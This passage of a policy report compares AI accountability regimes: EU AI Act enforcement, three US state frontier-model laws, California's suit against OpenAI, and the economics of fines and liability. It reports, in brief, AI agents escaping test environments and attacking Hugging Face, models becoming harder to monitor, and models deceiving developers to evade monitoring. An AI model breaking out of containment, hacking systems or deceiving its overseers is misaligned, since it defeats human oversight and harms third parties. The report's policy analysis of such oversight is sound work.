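The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into more specific steps. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55, so it concerns only the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

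A company that follows the safety chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each new model, it then examines at least four dangers: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. It may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also secure the model's weights, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, and send the AI Office a report on each model it releases.

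This resembles the Seoul commitments and shares their main weakness, which is that each company decides what level of risk it will accept. But an official now reads the framework and can object to it, so a company that sets an absurdly high threshold would have to persuade the AI Office that it had mitigated the risk.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

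Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't free it from any duty, because the duties come from the Act. The code is one way for a company to show that it has met them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the choice in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as signing the code or complying with its three chapters another way. A company that doesn't sign has to design its own method and defend it. A signatory that departs from the code hasn't automatically broken the law, since it may still be able to show that it met the underlying duty, and the AI Office can fine it only for breaching the Act.

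Signing the code brings providers a friendlier relationship with the AI Office. In guidelines reproduced by EUbusiness, the Commission promised that the office would work closely with providers during the first year of the duties, "in particular" those that adhered to the code.

### From a question to a fine

Enforcement usually starts with technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and company staff go over how the company assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these dialogues the Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission may use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't enough.

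**Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's official text of *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

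**Model evaluation (Article 92).** The Commission can test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect eight days after the enforcement powers, sets out the details. Officials can ask for much more than ordinary customers get, including the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they tested and so let it prepare the model for those questions.

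When the Commission chooses an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the expert's independence but may leave fewer candidates, since people who can test frontier models have often learned by testing them for developers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Withdrawing a model does not remove existing copies if its weights are public.

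If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before completing a full investigation, based on preliminary evidence of an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market and are the closest the EU regime has to an emergency stop.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. The higher figures in some news reports, up to €35 million or 7%, come from other parts of the Act. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, ignoring a request for information, misleading officials, refusing access to a model or disobeying an Article 93 measure.

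Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets blacked out, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

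**Judicial review.** A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, with a further appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can uphold, annul, lower or raise a fine. Such cases often take years, so a contested fine may be decided long after newer models have replaced the one at issue.

### The first four months

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm acts for providers, gives that date, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had been sent them. Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' briefings, gives 29 August. That date, a Saturday, probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions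 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on that weekend.

The first set of requests covered safety and security: how providers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor use after release. The second set covered copyright and training data. Mondaq says that the Commission sent the second set to the 30-odd companies because they had neither published a training summary nor joined the informal talks. Borak's report, which relies on a Commission spokesman, links the same number to both subjects. Nobody has published the list, so it isn't clear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

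If Mondaq is right, more than 30 companies still had not published a training summary a year after the duty to do so began. Some may have been within their rights, since older models have until 2027. But this duty is the easiest of all to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a summary. Many providers seem to have done little while the Commission could not fine them.

The requests were headed "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system (a finished product, as opposed to the model inside it), though they can be fined for a false answer. But Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and provides that the company "shall supply the information requested".

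The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July gave the AI Office specific incidents to ask about. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, officials said on 31 July in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, Euronews reported on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

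In October, only the names of two recipients may have been new, not the questions. Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, which match the topics of August's safety questions. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

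In a further round of questions in November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information when the newsletter was published on 24 November. An open letter that Uuk describes urged it to move on to evaluations, withdrawals and fines.

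Four months of enforcement have produced requests for information and, as far as is publicly known, no stronger measures. That is slow compared with how quickly the companies release models, though not by the standards of EU investigations. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra ten days after the first requests went out.

### Does the Act reach a model still under test?

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The July incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on them.

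Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his view, because it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing something on the market means supplying it commercially, and OpenAI didn't supply its escaped agents to anybody.

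The Commission accepts part of this. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison gives a reason to regulate the escape, but it doesn't show that the Act does so. The Commission has better arguments in the Act's text. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing a systemic-risk model, which may be months before release. The power to keep a model off the market by interim order would also be of limited use if a provider could never infringe the Act before release.

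None of this is decisive. Scannell could reply that a company must do certain work during development only if it later sells the model. A Commission regulation on procedure also cannot extend the Act. The narrower reading seems to fit the Act's wording better for a model that never reaches the market.

The dispute matters less for the current requests than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU and must meet the full set of duties for those. How a company contains a model under test is evidence of how well it manages risk generally, so the Commission can plausibly ask about it even on Scannell's reading. The exclusion also covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a company testing a model already on sale. The Commission would need its wider reading to fine a company for the escape of an unreleased model.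 Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, notes that the wider reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

Either answer leaves a gap in EU oversight. If Scannell is right, a developer can run a very capable model internally for months without any EU obligations for it, and the Act never covers a model that the developer shelves before release. If the Commission is right, its power over testing begins only after a model has escaped and done something in Europe, so officials still couldn't inspect an insecure test environment beforehand, when an inspection would do the most good.

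### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

The powers are broad on paper, but using them requires staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38. These counts cover different groups at different times and may overlap, so they can't be added together. The safety staff probably number in the dozens.

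Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, an advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement, considers the planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A few dozen people could still supervise a few companies reasonably well if they concentrated on the most capable models, but they would struggle if they had to read thousands of pages from each provider and also follow up with each one about copyright.

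A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission. Most are academics, and they serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk, advise on how to test models and ask the Commission to request information from a provider. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Panel member Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Because panel members only advise and most have other jobs, they cannot replace permanent staff who can spend weeks examining a company's systems.

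Companies that build on a model can also report suspected breaches by its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They may notice poor documentation or a change in the model's behaviour, but they cannot see how the provider tests the model before release.

The AI Office therefore depends on the developer's own account. Under Article 55 the company evaluates its model, estimates the risk and writes the report, and so far officials have responded by asking for more documents. Supporters of the open letter in Uuk's newsletter, including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computation and test results. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason not to lie, but it helps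 less when a company misses a dangerous capability and honestly reports that it found none.

Political pressure may also limit what the Commission does. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

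### What the EU regime guarantees so far

The EU rules most clearly guarantee disclosure to officials. They required OpenAI and Anthropic to give the Commission more information than the companies had volunteered, whereas the White House accord gives nobody outside the companies the power to require disclosure. The public gets much less information than officials do, because most of what companies send to the Commission is confidential.

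The Act imposes duties of conduct that a company can't drop as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It is less clear whether companies fulfil them. There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet tested a frontier model under Article 92, and until it does, it relies mostly on what companies tell it. There is also no good evidence that the Act has changed how companies test or contain their models. The companies' own pauses in the summer of 2026 followed accidents, and nobody has shown that the new powers influenced them.

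The Act doesn't guarantee that serious harm won't occur. The attack on Hugging Face happened eleven months after the duties took effect but three weeks before the Commission could enforce them, so it is weak evidence of how well enforcement works. A better test will come when the Commission believes a model is too dangerous to sell and its developer disagrees.

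## Accountability rules in the United States

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, so most legal duties specific to frontier developers come from three state laws. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. Only California's was in force in early December 2026.

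### Three laws with one design

The table is based on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
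| Large developer | Group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Same, and must describe it "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours from having reason to believe it happened |
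| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |

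Companies that train a frontier model but earn less than $500 million a year have lighter duties. They must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. But all three acts reserve their main penalties for large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk a fine under it.

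Revenue is also an odd way to decide which developers count as large. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the heavier duties. New York originally identified large developers by computation but switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

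The shorter reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois apply only to critical safety incidents, which all three states define narrowly. A developer's loss of control of a model qualifies only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company might therefore not have to report an expensive break-in by its model.

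New York's act creates an office to administer it, funded by developers, within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office may write regulations, including new reporting and publication duties, without new legislation. A large developer must also file a statement of its owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, or pay $1,000 for each day it fails to do so. Illinois has the same filing requirement and daily penalty. Neither act lets officials reject a filing because they think a model is dangerous.

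New York's final RAISE Act is much weaker than the bill its legislature first passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The final act also lacks the original bill's ban on large developers deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

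From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. This is a stronger check than the one in the White House accord because a developer can be penalized for skipping the audit. But the auditor checks only whether the developer met the act's requirements and followed its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough. California has since passed its own laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

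### How a promise becomes a legal duty

In all three states, the developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish the framework, breaking it or misdescribing it. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer decides what to write about each. The topics include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks from its internal use of the model.

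The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities laws, which require a company to describe an investment honestly but don't stop it from selling a bad one.

In a hypothetical example of how this affects a company that makes a demanding promise, two large developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release similar models.

- Alder's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for hacking skills. It also promises that Alder won't release a model that breaks into a simulated company network in more than 5% of attempts.
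- Birch's framework promises that staff will test for hacking skills, and that executives will consider the results and any safeguards before release.

Both companies are in a hurry and skip the outside test. Their own staff find that each model succeeds in 12% of attempts. Executives at both companies discuss the result, approve the release and announce that they followed their frameworks.

| What both companies did | Alder | Birch |
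|---|---|---|
| Skipped the outside test | Broke its framework | Broke no promise |
| Released a model that succeeded in 12% of attempts | Broke its framework | Broke no promise |
| Announced that they had followed their frameworks | Made a false statement | Made a true statement |

If a court treated these as three violations, Alder could owe up to $3 million in California, while Birch would owe nothing for the same conduct with an equally dangerous model. Because the stricter promise carries more legal risk, a cautious lawyer would advise both companies to make a less strict one, as Birch did.

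Birch's framework must describe how the company defines thresholds and applies safeguards, which limits how vague it can be, at least on paper. New York requires the description "in detail", and the state's new office could ask for more information. But no court has decided how vague a framework can be, and a company could describe a very weak process in great detail.

Publicity may hurt Birch more than the Attorney General can. Birch must publish a risk summary when it releases its model, and a bank choosing between the two models could see from it that nobody outside the company had tested Birch's. Birch could redact some details for security reasons, but it couldn't claim that its model posed little risk unless it held that view in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

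Alder could change its promise by raising its limit from 5% to 15% before the release. Because the acts allow 30 days to publish and justify a change, the company could apparently release the model the next day and explain itself weeks later, although the change might appear sooner in the report due at release. This flexibility makes it less risky for a company to start with a demanding framework, but it also means that the public can't rely on the 5% limit at the time of a release, when it is most needed.

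It is still unclear whether SB 53 has led companies to write vaguer frameworks. Less than two months after the act took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, as one would expect if companies were responding to this incentive. But the company's stated reasons would have applied without SB 53 too.

### "Trust but verify"

The policy argument for this design is "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and presents it as a way to ease the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. The state lets developers design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, but it requires them to disclose evidence about the results and gives public bodies some power to check their claims.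 Legislators can then use what they learn to write better laws.

Singer and colleagues have some ties to the policy they defend. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the California report. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Still, Singer and colleagues acknowledge the law's gaps. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

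A January 2026 Stanford analysis criticised the approach for requiring no particular level of safety. Birch, for example, complied with the law while releasing a model that Alder's framework would have kept off the market. SB 53's introductory findings state that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the act's operative sections impose no general duty of care.

Defenders can reply that nobody knows what safety level to write into law. It would be hard to justify 5% rather than 3% or 20% as the highest acceptable score on a hacking test, and a different test would give different scores. This is a good argument against a fixed number but a weaker one against a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, like the one in New York's original bill. Courts apply such duties to doctors and carmakers without a number for every danger. A general duty does leave developers uncertain,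 because they might learn only at trial, years later, that a judge or jury considered their safeguards unreasonable.

SB 53's provisions for verification are also weak. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports but, unlike the EU's AI Office, has no power under the act to inspect a developer or test a model. California relies more on employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations, and on the Attorney General, who must suspect a problem before investigating it.

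The argument that SB 53 will produce evidence for better laws hasn't had a proper test yet. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three will combine and anonymise the information, so legislators may learn how often incidents happen without the public learning which companies had them.

### California sues under older law

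No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. California has instead relied on older law in its main case against a frontier developer, over the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Around the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider investigation into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

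California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state calls this a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, and also alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". The state has yet to prove its allegations.

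These legal grounds don't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its safety framework. Bonta can argue that testing a dangerous model in a flawed environment was wrong in itself, even if no document forbade it. SB 53 allows this because its duties add to those in other laws. A company like Birch could therefore comply with SB 53 and still lose a lawsuit over its conduct.

The case may force a court to consider what a careful developer should do, which SB 53 mostly leaves to developers. But the court would do so after an incident, for one company and on one set of facts, and a settlement might leave the question unanswered. The suit may also give companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a plaintiff could use a detailed framework to argue that the company knew which precautions it should have taken.

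### What the federal government can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. If Alder had falsely advertised its model as independently tested, the FTC could pursue it for deception even though no federal law required such a test.

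The FTC's power to act against deception covers any developer that makes public claims, regardless of its revenue or home state. But it has the same weakness as the state laws, because a company that promises less is harder to catch making a false claim. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order first, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

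The FTC can prove that a practice is "unfair" without showing that a company made a false statement. But it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. This could be difficult when the danger comes from a private experiment that ends without serious harm. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September 2026 that includes both companies, though an investigation doesn't establish that any company broke the law.

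A federal order of June 2026 provides for government review of models before release, but participation is voluntary. A review could in principle find a danger before the public is exposed to it, whereas the state acts mainly require developers to describe their own findings by the day of release. But the developer that most needs outside review may decline it, so the order is closer to a voluntary guardrail than to an accountability rule.

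The temporary suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 was a much stronger intervention. The government used discretionary power, and no published standard specified how dangerous a model had to be before it could intervene or what the developer had to do to end the suspension. None of the three state acts gives officials a comparable power to take a model off the market because of what it can do.

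Discretion is useful when officials discover a danger that nobody anticipated. It also makes it hard for developers to know in advance what they must do, and for anyone else to tell whether the government would treat a rival's equally dangerous model the same way. A government could use the power too often, too rarely, or to punish a company it disliked. One suspension shows that the government can restrict a model quickly, but doesn't guarantee that it would restrict the next dangerous one.

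A bill proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would introduce federal penalties that accumulate daily, giving a company more reason to correct a breach the longer it continues. The state acts cap their main penalties per violation.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call *pre-emption*, but its attempts to do so for AI have failed so far. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove an AI provision aimed at state laws from a larger bill, and in the autumn House Republicans considered adding a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

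The White House then issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The order can pressure states, but it can't repeal their statutes. To override a statute, the administration would have to persuade Congress to pass a law or a court to strike the statute down. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act after the order was issued.

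In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the federal AI law it wants. According to Hayden, writing for the Institute for Family Studies in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, the law would pre-empt state AI regulation and impose rules that the administration considers "minimally burdensome." The administration argues that different rules in each state create an expensive patchwork, and CSIS notes the administration's concern that overregulation will discourage AI development. Hayden replies that state laws show a growing public consensus and are not a "patchwork."

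The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three frontier acts share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". A developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. But the acts could diverge, especially if New York's office uses its power to write new rules. Some companies would have good reason to prefer a single federal law even if it were no weaker than the state acts.

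The effect of pre-emption on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress adopted the same duties nationally, developers would deal with one regulator and the public would lose little. If it only abolished the state acts, developers would no longer have a specific legal duty to publish a framework or follow it. The FTC could still act against deceptive claims, but a company could avoid most of that risk by claiming less. Some state officials support federal action. Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, according to the California Department of Justice.

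All three states have provided for federal rules that might partly replace their own. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets standards for reporting incidents that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, California and New York can let developers follow those standards instead. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole act this way, but only if the federal standard also required equivalent independent audits. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would break state law. State law could therefore make otherwise voluntary federal guidance legally enforceable.

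## What fines and damages can deter

The maximum penalties in these laws range from $1 million per violation in California to 3% of worldwide turnover in the European Union. These maximums alone don't show whether the penalties will deter a company, because it will also consider what it could gain by breaking a rule and how likely it is to have to pay.

### When a fine outweighs the gain

In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than that of spending the same time and money on something else. He considered tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary, so the idea applies fairly easily to companies.

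Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company *G*. With probability *p*, an authority detects the breach and makes the company pay a fine *F*, which leaves it with *G* − *F*. Otherwise the company keeps all of *G*. On average it gets

*p*(*G* − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*G* = *G* − *pF*

If obeying the rule would earn nothing extra, the fine deters the breach only when

*pF* ≥ *G*

This version assumes the company cares only about the average result. The same expected fine would deter a cautious company more and a risk-seeking one less.

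Suppose a developer with a turnover of $40 billion could gain $500 million by skipping a required risk assessment and launching ahead of a rival. The EU caps the fine at 3% of turnover, which is $1.2 billion for this company. Even the maximum fine deters the company only if it thinks its chance of paying is at least 500/1,200, or about 42%. If it puts that chance at one in three, it expects to lose $400 million and gain $500 million, so it skips the assessment.

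A single Californian penalty of $1 million can't deter this breach even if detection is certain, because the company would still be $499 million ahead. To cancel that gain, the state would need to prove 500 violations and win the maximum penalty for each. *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't explain how to count violations. A court might count every false statement, or every day without a published framework, but one skipped assessment looks like one violation. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the legislature amended the bill to cut the maximum from $10 million, at which 50 violations would have been enough.

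The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, but turnover can be a poor guide to what a developer gains from a breach. A developer with $1 billion in sales risks a fine of at most about $30 million, while releasing a new model first might add billions to its value. For the larger developer, any breach worth more than $1.2 billion would be profitable even if the AI Office caught every breach.

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine. Becker pointed out that raising the fine is usually cheaper for the state, since better detection takes more investigators and judges. But legislators have capped the fines for frontier developers, so an authority already fining at the cap can deter more breaches only by catching more of them.

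### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omitted factors make a fine a weaker deterrent than it looks. A company may not pay until years after the breach. If the hypothetical developer discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to paying about $745 million today. Authorities also don't always impose the maximum fine.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. For example, an order to withdraw a model may cost far more than the accompanying fine. The table shows how much these factors matter for the same $500 million breach.

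| What the developer loses if the authority succeeds | Lowest chance of success that deters the breach |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion fine, paid at once | 42% |
| $1.2 billion fine, paid after five years | 67% |
| $600 million fine, paid at once | 83% |
| $1.2 billion fine and $800 million in lost sales | 25% |
| One penalty of $1 million | None; the breach always pays |
| 1,000 penalties of $1 million | 50% |

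Customers may also leave, but only if they hear about the breach and care about it. A bank might drop a developer that leaks the bank's data, but it has less reason to drop one that puts strangers at risk.

Lawsuits can also expose a company's internal records, because each side in an American civil case can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. One suit over a 2025 murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overrode safety objections" before a release, Fortune (2025) reported. The suit also accuses Microsoft of approving that release while knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If internal messages support those claims, regulators and other plaintiffs may be able to use them as well, which an executive might reasonably fear more than a $1 million penalty.

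The formula also omits personal liability, because it treats a company as a single decision-maker. An executive can earn a bonus for launching on time while shareholders pay the fine. Suing executives personally, as the Greenwich suit does by naming Altman as a defendant, reduces this mismatch, though companies often cover their executives' legal costs or buy insurance that does.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

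A fine goes to the state and may not require anyone to have been harmed. Damages go to a victim, who normally has to prove both the harm and its cause.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, describes the two basic rules. Under *negligence*, whoever caused the harm pays only if they took less care than a court considers reasonable, while under *strict liability* they pay however careful they were. Courts mostly use negligence and reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

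Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause a $100 million accident, and the developer can choose how much to spend on safeguards.

| Spending on safeguards | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $3 million | 4% | $4 million | $7 million |
| $6 million | 2% | $2 million | $8 million |

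Society does best if the developer spends $3 million. Under strict liability, the developer bears every cost in the last column, so it spends $3 million to keep its total to $7 million. Under negligence, if the court also regards $3 million as reasonable care, the developer can spend that and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay $10 million, so it again spends $3 million.

The two rules differ in how many models the developer will release. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining $4 million of expected harm, so it bears only part of the cost of each release. Shavell shows that this encourages people to do too much of a risky activity, even when they do it carefully. He also says that negligence gives companies too little reason to do things that courts find hard to assess, such as research and development. So a developer might install every existing safeguard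 and still do too little to invent better ones.

To find a company negligent, a court must know what reasonable care would have been, which is much harder for a frontier model than for a driver at a junction. If courts make mistakes, companies may be too cautious. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care was, but the victim must still prove that the developer's model caused the harm.

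*Product liability* makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. In most American states, a victim can claim that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger, without proving carelessness. Design claims often still resemble negligence claims, though, because many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design.

### How a company's own documents become evidence

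A published standard can help a court decide what reasonable care means. A developer that followed a respected standard can cite that as evidence of care, and one that ignored it would have to explain why. But compliance usually isn't a complete defence in American negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. A federal appeals court held the owners responsible even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse weak safeguards just by showing that its rivals had equally weak ones.

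A safety framework can likewise help the company as well as the plaintiff, by showing that it had a sensible plan for the danger.

Lawyers are already using a developer's published rules in this way. A family that sued OpenAI in 2026 alleges that ChatGPT helped their daughter, who had epilepsy, stop taking her medication before she died. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models must refuse to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user says, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medical advice.

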